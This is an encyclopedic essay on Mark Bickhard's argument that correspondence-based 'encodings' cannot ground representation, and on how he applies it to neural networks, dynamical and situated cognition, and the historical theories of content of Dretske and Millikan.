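# Mark Bickhard's critique of connectionist and dynamical models of representation

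## Encodings and interactive representation

Mark Bickhard's critique of encodingism, an argument in the philosophy of cognitive science, concerns what makes a state inside a person, an animal or a machine a representation. A representation, such as the belief that a kettle is boiling, is about something and can be right or wrong about it. Many philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers explain representation by correspondence. On this account, a state represents a thing outside the system because it regularly occurs when that thing is present. Bickhard thinks this explanation fails and that no refinement of the correspondence will fix it. His own view, interactivism, is that representation arises when a system's states indicate which further interactions are possible.

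Bickhard works in philosophy and psychology at Lehigh University, where he holds a named chair in cognitive robotics and the philosophy of knowledge, according to *Mark Bickhard's Home Page*. He sets out the critique in a long journal article, *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993). A much shorter paper, *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, outlines it; his list *Publications Chronologically* dates this paper to 1991. The fullest statement is *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1995), a book he wrote with the computer scientist Loren Terveen, which applies the critique in a survey of the field that includes symbolic AI systems, neural networks and robotics. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, still draw on interactivism to argue that consciousness depends on metabolism and that computation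 alone cannot produce it.

Connectionism, the modelling of cognition with neural networks, is one of Bickhard's main targets. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number, its activation, and each connection has a number, its weight, which determines how strongly one unit affects another. A typical unit multiplies each incoming activation by the connection's weight, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum: a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ). An activation pattern is the set of activations across a group of units at one moment. In training, a program shows the network many examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the difference. After enough training on photographs, a certain activation pattern may occur for nearly every picture of a dog and for little else. Connectionists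 commonly take this pattern to represent dogs. Bickhard disagrees, and his argument starts from something much simpler than a network.

### What an encoding is

In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter "S". This is useful because a telegraph operator can send dots down a wire but cannot send a letter. Bit patterns in a computer are useful in a similar way, because a machine can store and rearrange them faster than is possible with ink on paper. Both codes change the form of a representation but not its content, which is whatever makes a representation of a dog represent a dog, rather than something else or nothing at all. The three dots take their content from "S", which already had it. Bickhard takes all encodings to work this way, each standing in for another representation and taking its content from it.

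Bickhard objects to encodingism, the assumption that all representation, including the most basic, consists of encodings. He does not object to encodings themselves, which he calls "quite, even essentially, useful" in the 1991 paper. Few people would explain the assumption in terms of Morse code, and they are more likely to describe a representation as something with a known content or as something that corresponds to a thing in the world. Much of Bickhard's case depends on showing that both descriptions still rely on the idea of one thing standing in for another.

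When the content is already known, an encoding borrows it from an existing representation. A small cross on a map represents a church for a reader who knows that the cross is a symbol and what it stands for. That reader already has some way of representing churches, and the cross stands in for it. This borrowing is harder to see than in Morse code because the original representation is in the reader's head rather than on a printed chart.

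A correspondence can exist without any convention or reader, but it is an encoding only for someone who knows about it and can already represent what the encoding stands for. Bickhard's *Interactivism* (2009), a later restatement of the view, gives the example of a neutrino detector in a mine, whose count varies with the fusion processes in the sun. The count informs someone about the sun only if they can already represent neutrino counts, solar fusion and the relation between them. For that person it is a valuable encoding, because it gives knowledge of a place no instrument can visit. It does not represent the sun for the detector, or for a miner who has never heard of fusion.

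The idea Bickhard uses most often against his opponents is observer semantics, meaning content that exists only for the user, designer or observer who knows what a state corresponds to. A programmer who names a variable "temperature" supplies content of this kind, and the program has no access to it. It is easier to mistake an observer's content for the system's own when the system is an animal. Bickhard describes a scientist who finds that certain patterns of activity in a frog's visual system go with certain patterns of light, after which the frog flicks its tongue and eats a fly. The scientist concludes that the neural activity encodes the light. But only the scientist has observed both the activity and the light, and the frog knows nothing about light patterns. Bickhard accepts that frogs have representations and that the correspondence helps explain how a frog feeds itself, but he denies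 that it determines what the frog represents.

### The incoherence argument

If every encoding borrows its content, a theory on which all representation is encoding has to explain where the content comes from in the first place. Bickhard argues that it cannot. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An encoding has content only by taking it from another representation.
2. A chain of such borrowings can be long, but it must end somewhere. An endless chain would never deliver any content to the top.
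3. So there is a lowest level of representations, and these do not take their content from other representations.
4. Suppose, with encodingism, that the representations at this lowest level are encodings too, and call one of them X.
5. X has no other representation to borrow from. The only source left is X itself, which yields "X represents whatever it is that X represents", and that gives X no content.
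6. Without content X is not an encoding, which contradicts step 4.

It follows that if there are any representations, some of them are not encodings. A closed loop of encodings would not avoid this conclusion, because if the dots stood in for the letter and the letter stood in for the dots, neither would have any content to give the other.

The lowest level cannot get its content by standing in for things in the world, because those things have no content to borrow. A state that occurs when a cup is on the table could borrow content only from a representation of the cup, not from the cup itself, and at the lowest level there is no such representation. Defining X with "X represents cups" instead of "X stands in for 'cup'" does not solve the problem. Bickhard treats the two definitions as minor variants, because whoever gives the first must already have a representation of cups in order to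 say what X is to represent, and X gets its content from that representation.

A defender of correspondence can do better by rejecting step 1 for the basic level. On this view, nobody stipulates what X represents. Cups reliably cause X, and that causal regularity gives X its content even if no one knows about it, including the system that X belongs to. The six steps don't refute this view, because X is then no longer an encoding in Bickhard's sense. His separate objection is that causal regularities are everywhere and each one comes with others. In the 2009 chapter he points out that retinal activity caused by a table is also causally linked to the light, to the table as it was a minute ago, to the trees that supplied the wood and to the solar fusion that fed the trees. Something has to single out the table as what the activity represents, and if a theorist does this, the content is the theorist's.

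So the argument needs a premise that the numbered version leaves out, namely that content must be available to the system that has the representation. If that is true, a bare causal regularity is not enough for representation. A philosopher who thinks a system can have states whose content it cannot access will see no contradiction in basic representations fixed by causes, and will want a reason for the premise. Bickhard's reason is that representation is something a system uses. If content affects what a scientist writes about the frog but nothing the frog does, it is hard to see why it should count as the frog's.

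Bickhard finds the same circle in some much older problems. Sceptics ask how anyone can check a representation against the world if we have access to the world only through representations, since every check would then compare one encoding with another. The psychologist Jean Piaget objected that representations can't be copies of the world, because a mind would already have to know the world to copy it. Bickhard thinks both arguments are sound but show only that basic representations are not encodings. If there is another kind of representation, the arguments don't rule out knowledge of the world.

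A second argument concerns the origin of representation. Nothing represented anything shortly after the Big Bang, but some things do now, so representation must have emerged at least once from something that was not representational. This may happen again whenever a child or an animal learns something really new. Encodings cannot explain this emergence, because each one depends on an earlier representation. Combining encodings does not explain where the basic ones came from, just as combining atoms does not explain where atoms came from. Bickhard concludes that if encodingism were true, representation could never have begun.

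Jerry Fodor had seen part of the difficulty. He argued that learning cannot create new basic concepts and inferred that they must be innate. Bickhard replies that this only moves the problem from learning to evolution. If there is no coherent way for basic content to come from something without content, evolution cannot produce it either. The reply has force against Fodor, but the argument from emergence does not by itself favour interactivism over a causal theory, whose defenders can also describe regularities coming first and representation later. The argument requires any theory, including Bickhard's, to build representation out of parts that one can describe without mentioning representation.

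### How an indication can be false

Bickhard begins with the problem of what an organism should do next. A bacterium keeps swimming if it is moving up a sugar gradient, and tumbles and changes direction if it is moving down one. In this case, a condition simply triggers an action. In the 2009 chapter's example, a frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes overhead. The frog has to select among several possible actions, so it needs continuously updated internal indications of which actions are possible. On the interactivist view, representation originates in these indications.

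The 1991 paper illustrates this with a very simple machine. A subsystem interacts with its surroundings and finishes in one of two internal states, A or B, depending partly on how the subsystem works and partly on the surroundings. The subsystem is part of a larger system that has goals. When goal G202 is active, the larger system carries out strategy S27 if the subsystem has finished in A, and strategy S433 if it has finished in B.

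On its own, the subsystem sorts environments into those that would leave it in state A and those that would leave it in state B. Bickhard calls this differentiation, which means ending in different internal states in different environments without thereby representing anything about them. An observer could study all the A environments, find that most of them contain flies, and conclude that A encodes flies, but nothing in the machine corresponds to that discovery. State A also cannot be mistaken. If a drifting seed leaves the subsystem in A, the seed's surroundings are an A environment too, because an A environment is by definition one that produces A.

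The link from A to S27 makes S27 the strategy to use after A, and so implies something about the environment, which Bickhard words as "A type environments are strategy S27 type environments". This can be false, because an environment can produce A even if S27 will not work there. If S27 is a frog's flick of the tongue that ends in a meal, it will succeed where there is a fly and fail where there is a seed. In the second case, the indication that S27 would work was false. The content of the indication is only something like "flicking and eating will work here". It does not include flies, but it is enough for the frog because the places where it flicks mostly do contain them.

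In Bickhard's later terms, differentiation gives a system contact with its environment and indication gives it content. He thinks correspondence theories mistakenly equate contact with content, so that a state represents whatever it is in contact with. Textbooks on the senses, for instance, describe cells that "encode" lines or frequencies. Bickhard accepts the findings but redescribes the cells as differentiators, which an animal needs to set up the right indications, and he redescribes trained networks in the same way.

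Bickhard's 1993 article defines a goal as a switch, so that a goal does not have to be a representation of how things should be. If it did, the machine would have a representation before it reached A, and the account would fail the condition that the emergence argument imposed. The switch keeps activating some process until a certain internal condition holds, then passes control elsewhere. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, and no part of the device has to represent warmth. The article also separates two ways for a strategy to fail. It may never reach any of its own end states, for example by looping endlessly, in which case the indication was false. Or it may run to completion without satisfying the goal's switch, which Bickhard counts as an error about means. Both failures are conditions inside the system, so it can in principle use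 them, for instance to start a search for a better strategy. Bickhard uses a biological theory of function to explain what makes a result a failure for the system and not just an event.

This definition of representation is easy to satisfy. Bickhard says that even single-celled organisms could have control structures of the minimal kind, and he counts this in the account's favour, because something that appears only in complicated systems would have had little chance to evolve. Readers who expected the term "representation" to distinguish minds from simple mechanisms may be less satisfied. He replies that there is a long series of additions to a very simple beginning, with no sharp line along the way.

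It is less certain how far the additions can go towards explaining how people represent things like cups and numbers, which are very different from "S27 will work here". For objects, Bickhard adapts Piaget. A child's toy block offers many possible interactions, such as looking at it from one side, turning it over or dropping it, and each of these leads to the others. The whole set stays available when the child puts the block in a box or leaves the room, because the child can open the box or come back, but not if the block is burned. On this proposal, representing the block means having a web of indications that holds together through some changes and not others. For numbers, he suggests a second system that interacts with the first and represents properties of how it works, much as the first represents properties of its surroundings. These are sketches, and Bickhard presents the 1993 model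 as covering only the most minimal form of representation. They do allow for encodings, because a system with a large web of indications can set up a convenient internal stand-in for part of it. The stand-in takes its content from that part, as three dots in Morse code take theirs from "S".

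## Why trained activation patterns are not yet representations

Bickhard calls trained networks differentiators. In chapter 13 of their 1995 book, he and Terveen say that a real strength of connectionism is that training produces new differentiators. The programmer of a symbolic system has to decide in advance which categories it will distinguish, whereas a network that starts from random weights can learn to sort its inputs in ways that nobody wrote into it.

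The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a well-known network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to read English text aloud. The training data paired text with a code for the corresponding sounds. NETtalk's output began as random noise, later resembled babbling, and ended as fairly good pronunciation, even of text not in the training data. Analysis of the hidden units, which lie between input and output, revealed one characteristic activation pattern for consonants and another for vowels. The difference lay in the pattern across all the hidden units, so no single unit was responsible for vowels.

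Bickhard and Terveen see advantages in this distribution. A network that spreads its patterns over many units gets gradually worse as units fail, while a conventional program often stops working altogether. They also grant that some networks solve problems by settling into an attractor, an activation pattern that the network moves towards from many starting points and then stays in. A symbolic program would more often search through candidate solutions one at a time. But they don't think any of these strengths turns an activation pattern into a representation.

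### What training adds to a correspondence

In his 1993 article, Bickhard accepts that training sets up a correspondence between classes of input and activation patterns, so that in NETtalk vowels reliably produce one pattern and consonants another. But he argues that the network learns neither that this correspondence exists nor what the patterns correspond to. NETtalk's weights produce a certain pattern when the input contains a vowel, but they don't also record that the pattern goes with vowels. The researchers discovered that by comparing the patterns with the text. Anyone who calls the pattern a representation of vowels is relying on the researchers' comparison, so Bickhard concludes that the content is observer semantics. He objects to the kind of description the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives when it reports that NETtalk "learned to represent" consonants and vowels.

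Bickhard argues that encodings can never emerge from something non-representational. Training might seem to refute this, because NETtalk's vowel pattern did not exist until training produced it, whereas people stipulated the correspondences in Morse code and the laws of physics fix those between light and retinal cells. Bickhard answers that what emerged was a correspondence, and that a correspondence produced by training is no closer to being a representation than one with a lawful cause. This answer is consistent, but it leaves the argument from emergence no stronger against networks than against causal theories. Someone who already thinks the vowel pattern represents vowels will see NETtalk as a case of representation emerging.

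Whether people label the training data makes little difference to the objection. In Hebbian learning, for instance, a program strengthens the connections between units that are active together, without comparing the output with a desired one. A network trained this way can also learn to sort its inputs into useful classes. These classes depend more on regularities in the data than on a teacher, but an observer still has to identify what the network's activation patterns correspond to. In *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, Ressler (2003) raises a related doubt about both kinds of network. Ressler argues that claims about a network's own intentionality (the philosophical term for being about something) stay doubtful until someone has ruled out the programmer's intentionality as a factor in making those claims.

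### Swapping the labels

An invented example shows how much of a network's apparent content can come from its user. Suppose a classifier with two output units gives (0.9, 0.1) for photographs of cats and (0.1, 0.9) for photographs of dogs. The user interprets these outputs with a key, in which a high first number means "cat" and a high second number means "dog". If someone swaps the two animals in the key, the user will identify every cat as a dog. The network has no access to the key, so its weights and activations don't change, and it still gives (0.9, 0.1) for cats.

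The outputs may still have content of their own. If a printer swaps two entries in a French phrasebook, a tourist may take *chat* to mean "dog", but the word still means "cat". A defender of the network can say that (0.9, 0.1) also kept its content when the key changed, because cats produced this output in training and still do. The new key seems to be wrong, which would be odd if the key alone determined what the outputs meant. Bickhard could answer that a French word means something to its speakers, while the classifier's outputs so far mean something only to its user. The example therefore shows that the key does not give the network content, but leaves open whether something else does.

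Attempts to relate neural networks to formal logic face a more general version of this problem. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) points out that if any mapping from network states to logical interpretations is allowed, the same network encodes every knowledge base in every logic. It mentions a simple network that computes either OR or AND, depending on how one groups its states. A single unit that switches on when at least one of its two inputs is on shows how this can happen. If "on" means true, the unit computes OR. If "on" means false, its output is false whenever at least one input is false, so it computes AND. The paper's remedy is to restrict the mappings, for example to those that closely align the network's structure with that of the logic. This removes the frivolous readings, but it is a rule for interpreters, and a critic of Bickhard needs something that would favour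 one reading even if nobody were interpreting the network.

### Content fixed by history

The objection to trained patterns also depends on the premise that content must be available to the system itself. A reasonable reading of this premise is that a state's content must make some difference to what the system does. Bickhard often says that a network does not know what its patterns correspond to, which can sound as if a system must represent its own representations. That requirement would exclude his own simplest cases, such as bacteria, which have no knowledge of their indications.

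Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, makes the requirement more exact by distinguishing internal from external relations. A relation is internal to a thing if the thing could not be what it is without that relation. An arc of a circle could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre. Bickhard holds that a basic representation must be internally related to its content. An indication that a strategy will work here would be a different indication if its content were different. NETtalk's vowel pattern, by contrast, is a list of numbers, and the same list could occur in another network and correspond to something else. If its content has to be added from outside, someone must add it, and that person's own representations then need explaining.

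Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both developed accounts on which no one has to supply a state's content. They explain the content by the state's function, and the function by the state's history. Dretske's 1988 account concerns learning. Suppose an inner state of an animal tends to occur when food is near, and a certain movement succeeds only when food is near. If the animal makes the movement when it is in that state, it will often get food, and these successes strengthen the link between the state and the movement. The state comes to control the movement because it was correlated with food, and from then on its function is to indicate food. Millikan relies mainly on evolution. Even a diseased kidney that filters nothing is supposed to filter blood, because earlier kidneys were selected for filtering it. On her view, inner states can also have functions that come from their history, and their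 content depends on those functions.

The main strength of these accounts is that they separate a fact from its discovery. Kidneys filtered blood, and natural selection favoured those that did, long before there were biologists. A scientist who works out what a frog's neural activity is for may likewise be finding its content rather than supplying it. An animal's kidneys have a function even if the animal doesn't know it, so a defender can ask why the animal should have to know the content of its inner states. On a historical account, training on cats gave the classifier's pattern (0.9, 0.1) its function, and swapping the words in the key does not change this history. A critic may say that the function belongs to the people who chose the photographs and the desired outputs. But adults also choose many of the examples from which a child learns the word "cat", and the word still becomes the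 child's own.

History also helps explain how a representation can be false, which is hard to explain by present causes alone. If cows usually trigger a state but a horse on a dark night sometimes triggers it too, the state corresponds to cows or horses on dark nights, so its response to the horse is not an error. Fodor proposed that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones, but not the other way round. The horse would not trigger the state if cows did not, but cows would trigger it even if horses never did. Bickhard objects that a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter meets the same condition. The poison's ability to dock in the receptor depends on the neurotransmitter's, and not the reverse, but the result is at most a failure of function and involves no false representation. He concedes that Dretske and Millikan avoid this particular difficulty, since a state whose content is fixed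 by the past can fail to match the present.

### Bickhard's replies

In the 1993 article, Bickhard replies to such accounts under the heading "Too Many Correspondences". Retinal activity caused by a table also corresponds to many other things. Some theorists choose between these correspondences by asking which one makes the animal's later behaviour appropriate, and others by asking which one natural selection favoured. Bickhard allows that either method might find the correspondence that explains why the behaviour is useful, but he thinks the result is informative only to an observer. He argues that choosing one correspondence would be enough only if all of them were already representations.

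This reply to Dretske and Millikan is too quick, because they don't use function to choose among existing representations. They hold that the right history makes a correspondence a representation, much as a dent in the mud is a footprint only if a foot made it, whether or not anyone sees the dent.

Two dents of the same shape hold the same amount of rainwater, regardless of how they were made. Bickhard's better argument makes a similar point with a thought experiment he credits to Millikan, in which a lion comes into existence by accident and is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. On Millikan's account, the new lion's organs have no functions and its brain states have no content, because it has no evolutionary past. Yet it would hunt and digest exactly as the other lion does. Bickhard concludes that historical function is epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effect on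 anything the animal does.

In the same way, two network classifiers could have identical weights even though one was trained on photographs of cats and dogs and the other got its weights, by an extraordinary coincidence, from a random number generator. They would give the same output for every photograph, but if learning history determines content, only the first could represent cats.

Biology offers a less fanciful case, since a new organ must already do something useful before selection can favour it. Bickhard thinks this early usefulness is the basis of function. On his account, a part or process serves a function when it helps to maintain a system that would otherwise run down. A candle flame helps to maintain itself by melting wax and drawing in fresh air. The accidental lion's kidneys would therefore serve a function as soon as they started to filter its blood. This lets Bickhard describe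 success and failure without relying on evolutionary history, but rejecting Millikan's account of content then involves accepting a different theory of function.

Bickhard objects to Dretske's claim that a state comes to control a movement *because* of what it indicates. He says this "because" cannot be causal, since the animal has no access to the correlation or to what the state indicates, and only an outside explainer can relate the state to what it indicates. This objection seems weaker than the argument from the lions. Each time the animal made the movement near food, it got a meal, which strengthened the link between the state and the movement. The correlation therefore shaped the animal's nervous system through ordinary causes, without an explainer.

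Bickhard argues that very different pasts can produce the same present organism, so although its states have past causes, nothing the organism does can depend on which of those pasts it had. It therefore cannot use a content fixed by the past to detect its own errors. Dretske and Millikan can accept that the organism's behavior does not depend on which past it had, and reply that content explains how the animal came to be built as it is. History can provide content if content only has to explain why a system has the states it has, which makes a trained network at least a candidate for having representations, but not if content has to make a difference to what the system does next. The lion example shows that the historical view implies that the accidental lion represents nothing, but this does not refute the view, because its defenders can accept that implication.

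This dispute does not undermine the narrower claim that a trained correspondence is not enough for representation. Dretske and Millikan accept that claim, since they also require a function. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) cites the philosopher William Ramsey for the similar point that neurons do not represent a stimulus merely because they respond selectively to it. The paper also holds that every attempt so far at a naturalistic theory of content has presupposed the content it was meant to explain, which is close to Bickhard's view. Some philosophers respond instead by treating talk of neural representation as an informal gloss on the science.

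### Symbols built on networks

Many critics of connectionism have worried instead about how networks combine representations. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionism could not explain why. Some researchers have responded with hybrid systems, which include elements of symbolic processing in neural networks. Risto Miikkulainen built one in which several network modules share activation patterns as data and one module serves as a memory, so the system resembles a conventional computer. Stevan Harnad proposed using networks to give symbols their meaning. A network would learn to categorise sensory input, and the names of its categories would be the basic symbols of a symbolic system.

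Bickhard thinks that a symbol system of this kind has the same problem as the network. If the symbol "cat" stands in for the pattern (0.9, 0.1), the only content it can get from the pattern is the content the pattern already has. If the pattern merely corresponds to cats, neither has any content. Bickhard remarks in the 1991 paper that Harnad had made a critique much like his own but seemed to think that it applied only to symbols. Better methods of combination would not help, because they explain how to build "the cat chased the dog" out of parts but not what the parts are about. If Dretske or Millikan is right and the pattern does represent cats, the symbol can represent them too. A hybrid system therefore gives no separate reason for or against representation in networks.

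### Responses to the critique

Shalin (2000) reviewed Bickhard and Terveen's *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence* for *Minds and Machines*. Bickhard has since restated the charge. In *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor*, Mirski and Bickhard (2019) respond to a critic of the coding metaphor in neuroscience by arguing that encodingism harms models of cognition generally.

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, answered Bickhard from the connectionist side in an exchange about a different paper, on learning. Bickhard had argued there that the world cannot stamp the ability to interact onto a passive mind, so a learner must construct it by trial and error. In *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence*, Downes (2007) replies that repeated perceptions change the connections between neurons, much as waves build sandbars that alter later waves, and that no further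 construction is needed. But he does not defend the claim that the resulting patterns are representations. He thinks there are no mental representations at all, and that Bickhard's indications are no better than Fodor's encodings. He also thinks selection among variants cannot produce truth or meaning.

Bickhard answers that people and frogs are part of nature, so if they represent things, representation is part of nature too and needs an explanation. Downes says that this assumes what is in dispute. Bickhard adds that, on his account, representation consists in indications of possible interactions, not in the possibilities themselves. Downes calls this a sleight of hand, because the interactions are future events, which do not yet exist and so cannot be in the brain. But an indication like the one in Bickhard's 1991 machine exists now, as a link between an internal state and a strategy.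 This does not answer Downes's further objection that there is no fact, apart from our theories of the world, about what would happen if the system acted. Bickhard needs there to be such a fact, even in cases where the system never acts, because the truth of the indication depends on it.

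## What dynamical and situated approaches leave out

Like Downes, supporters of two other approaches in the 1990s often denied that there are mental representations, and they had working systems to support their view. The dynamical approach explains cognition as change in a system's state over time, usually with differential equations. The situated approach explains intelligent behaviour by an agent's continuing engagement with its surroundings rather than by an internal model. Bickhard accepts much of their case against encodings, but he objects that they gave up on representation instead of explaining how it arises.

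### Explaining behaviour without representation

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder compared two ways to keep a cotton mill's steam engine running at a steady speed as workers start and stop their machines. One is a program that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to adjust the steam valve and adjusts it. The other is James Watt's governor, a spindle that the engine turns, with two weighted arms on hinges. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

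Van Gelder described the arms with an equation:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms, ω the engine's speed, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. The terms on the right give the effects of spin, gravity and friction. A second equation describes how the engine's speed changes depending on the valve, and therefore on θ.

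When the engine runs steadily, the arms stay still and the first equation reduces to cos θ = g/(n²ω²l), so each speed corresponds to one angle. Van Gelder thought it was a mistake to conclude that the angle represents the speed. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind it, so the correspondence fails just when the governor is correcting the speed. The angle also keeps altering the speed it supposedly represents. He argued that the two equations fully explain the governor's behavior and that calling the angle a representation adds nothing to the explanation. He did not think that governors have minds, but he suggested that cognition might work more like a governor than like a computer program.

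Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar case with robots that worked in real offices. They had no central model of their surroundings. Instead, they ran several simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each with its own connection from sensors to motors. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped, without receiving any message that the robot had arrived at a can. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Brooks said that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings does not have to keep a map up to date.

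In developmental psychology, Esther Thelen and Linda Smith applied dynamical ideas to a mistake Piaget discovered. A baby of about nine months who has found a toy several times at place A will often reach for A again after watching someone hide it at place B. Piaget took this to mean that the baby's concept of an object was incomplete. Thelen and Smith attributed the mistake to how the sight of the toy combines with the lingering effects of earlier reaches. Smith, Thelen and colleagues later found that babies who sat for the A trials but stood for the B trial tended to reach correctly. This fits the dynamical explanation better than Piaget's, because standing up could well disrupt a habit of reaching but should not supply a missing concept.

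### Bickhard's objection

Bickhard had built interaction into his theory well before these debates. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, recalls that his 1973 dissertation described a system and its environment as two abstract machines, with the outputs of each serving as the inputs of the other. The state the system ends up in depends on how the environment responds to its outputs, as with states A and B in his 1991 machine. But the description of such a machine specifies only the order of its states, not how long each one lasts. A frog that flicks its tongue half a second late misses its meal, even if the flick comes in the right order. Bickhard therefore moved in the early 1980s to the mathematics of dynamical systems, which can describe timing.

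Bickhard also agrees with the roboticists about encodings. In *Whither Representation?*, he calls the standard conceptions of representation unnecessary for designing interactive agents and potentially very misleading (Bickhard, 1998). He disagrees with van Gelder, Brooks and Thelen about what follows from this. In *Normativity*, a commentary on an article about dynamical theories of child development, Allen and Bickhard (2011) trace the rejection of representation to the long dispute over whether knowledge is innate or comes from experience. They say that all parties "have accepted a false encoding notion of representation" and then reacted to its problems from within that framework.

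Bickhard criticizes connectionists for treating correspondences in their models as representations. He thinks many dynamicists share the connectionists' assumption that a representation would have to be an encoding, find that they can explain behaviour without encodings, and wrongly infer that there is no representation of any kind. The inference works only if encodings are the only possible representations. He does not claim that dynamical models contain encodings under another name.

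The debate about the governor fits this diagnosis. Van Gelder took a representation to be a state that stands in for something else. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the arm angle does stand in for the engine's speed, because the valve uses it that way. Van Gelder and Bechtel did not ask whether the governor indicates a possible interaction and could be wrong about it. On Bickhard's account, neither the governor nor a thermostat does this, so he can agree with van Gelder that the governor does not represent without concluding anything about frogs.

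Van Gelder allowed that some dynamical models of cognition might include representations, so "all parties" is too sweeping. In *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* he treated every cognitive system as a dynamical system and attributed the differences between research traditions to the kind of dynamical system each prefers. That view does not require rejecting representation. Bickhard's objection applies mainly to those who concluded that representation has no place in the science of behaviour.

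### From a candle flame to a frog

If dynamics alone does not explain representation, something has to be added, and Bickhard begins with why some things last. In his *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, an atom lasts because breaking it up would take more energy than usually reaches it, and it would last just as well in isolation. A candle flame, however, is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state of rest that an isolated system eventually reaches, and it goes out unless fuel and oxygen keep arriving.

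A flame helps keep itself far from equilibrium, unlike a vat of chemicals that depends entirely on pumps, so Bickhard calls the flame self-maintenant. For him, something serves a function for a system when it helps keep that system far from equilibrium. Functions are therefore relative to a system, and a parasite's heart can serve a function for the parasite while harming the host.

A flame cannot switch to another activity when it runs out of wax. A bacterium in a sugar gradient has two ways of maintaining itself, swimming and tumbling, and it switches between them as conditions change. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance. It requires a way to differentiate the conditions, at least two available activities, and a link between the differentiation and the selection of an activity. It also requires parts that change slowly enough to control the switching, which a flame lacks because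 everything in it is burning or about to burn.

Swimming helps the bacterium only under certain conditions. Bickhard calls these the *dynamic presuppositions* of swimming, and they may not hold. If the bacterium's sensors also respond to a sweetener it cannot digest, it will swim towards the sweetener and gain nothing. The bacterium cannot detect this error, because the sensors' response merely triggered the swimming and nothing inside the bacterium indicated what the result would be.

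The frog has to choose among several actions and does have internal indications of what each would lead to, so it can register a missed fly as an error. Allen and Bickhard distinguish the failure, which the frog receives as feedback, from the false presupposition behind it, that the frog's surroundings were suitable for tongue-flicking and eating. Bickhard takes this presupposition about the environment to be the indication's representational content.

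### Whether self-maintenance gives a norm

Words like "appropriate", "failure" and "error" are normative, meaning they concern how things should go as well as how they do go. A philosophical tradition usually traced to David Hume holds that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be the case. Bickhard argues that this relies on a narrow view of definition. If every new term merely abbreviated old ones, we could replace "ought" in any conclusion with factual terms, and no norm would remain. But terms can also get their meaning from the statements that contain them. David Hilbert, for example, held that the axioms of geometry define "point" and "line". We cannot always replace terms defined this way with other terms.

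Evert Beth proved that in standard first-order logic, anything definable in this implicit way is also definable explicitly. Bickhard replies that the two definitions then agree only in what they apply to, and that implicit definition is strictly more powerful in some other logical settings. He grants that this removes an obstacle without showing how to derive a norm. However, the obstacle may remain. Hilbert's axioms already contain the word "point", so statements that define "ought" in the same way would have to contain "ought", and a follower of Hume will ask why anyone who accepts only the facts should accept those statements.

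Bickhard's positive case rests on an asymmetry. In the 2016 article he observes that physics offers many distinctions, but few in which one side could count as better than the other. A flame, unlike an atom, has to be maintained, so some events help it continue and others end it. This difference does not depend on an observer. But a flame's need for oxygen to keep burning does not imply that it ought to keep burning. Allen and Bickhard write that a system which contributes to its own maintenance has "a normative stake in its own existence". A flame contributes to its own maintenance, but few people would say it has such a stake.

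Bickhard could do without the claim about flames. For the frog's indication to be false, it seems enough that something in the frog picks out an outcome and that the outcome does not occur. Self-maintenance would still explain why animals evolved such indications and why failures matter to them. But he ties truth to survival more tightly than this, and an indicated outcome can occur even when the action harms the animal. A frog might, for example, swallow a fly that will slowly poison it. According to the 1998 paper, an indication is true if the indicated internal outcome occurs, and here it does. According to *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, the indication presupposes whatever conditions would make the action help to maintain the frog, and those conditions are absent. The second account makes the indication false, but the frog can't detect the error because the indicated outcome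 occurred. Bickhard wants error to be detectable by the system and also to derive from self-maintenance, and in this case those two requirements conflict.

Reproduction causes another difficulty. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim up a river, spawn and die. The journey does not help the fish to persist, so it is dysfunctional by the standard of individual self-maintenance. Millikan's account counts the journey as functional, because selection favoured ancestors that made it. Bickhard could say that the system being maintained is the population rather than the fish. But the norm would then belong to the population, and he wanted one that belongs to the animal doing the representing.

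### Drescher's schemas and enactivism

The schema mechanism, a program Gary Drescher described in *Made-Up Minds* (1991), is one of the working systems closest to Bickhard's account. It controls a simulated infant with a hand and simple senses, and it learns *schemas*, each of which links a context and an action to an expected result. One schema might predict that moving the hand forward will produce a touch. If the prediction is right only sometimes, but tends to stay right once it has been right, the program creates a new "item", an on-off internal state, for the unknown condition that makes the difference. It can thus arrive at something like "there is an object in front of the hand" without a programmer supplying the category.

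In their 1995 book, Bickhard and Terveen regard this schema-learning program as close to interactivism but find some encoding left in its items. By itself, an item that turns on when the hand is in a certain place only corresponds to that place. On their view, the content is in the schema's prediction, which can be false. The remaining encoding has little effect on how the program works, because it learns from failed predictions regardless of what its author thinks the items represent.

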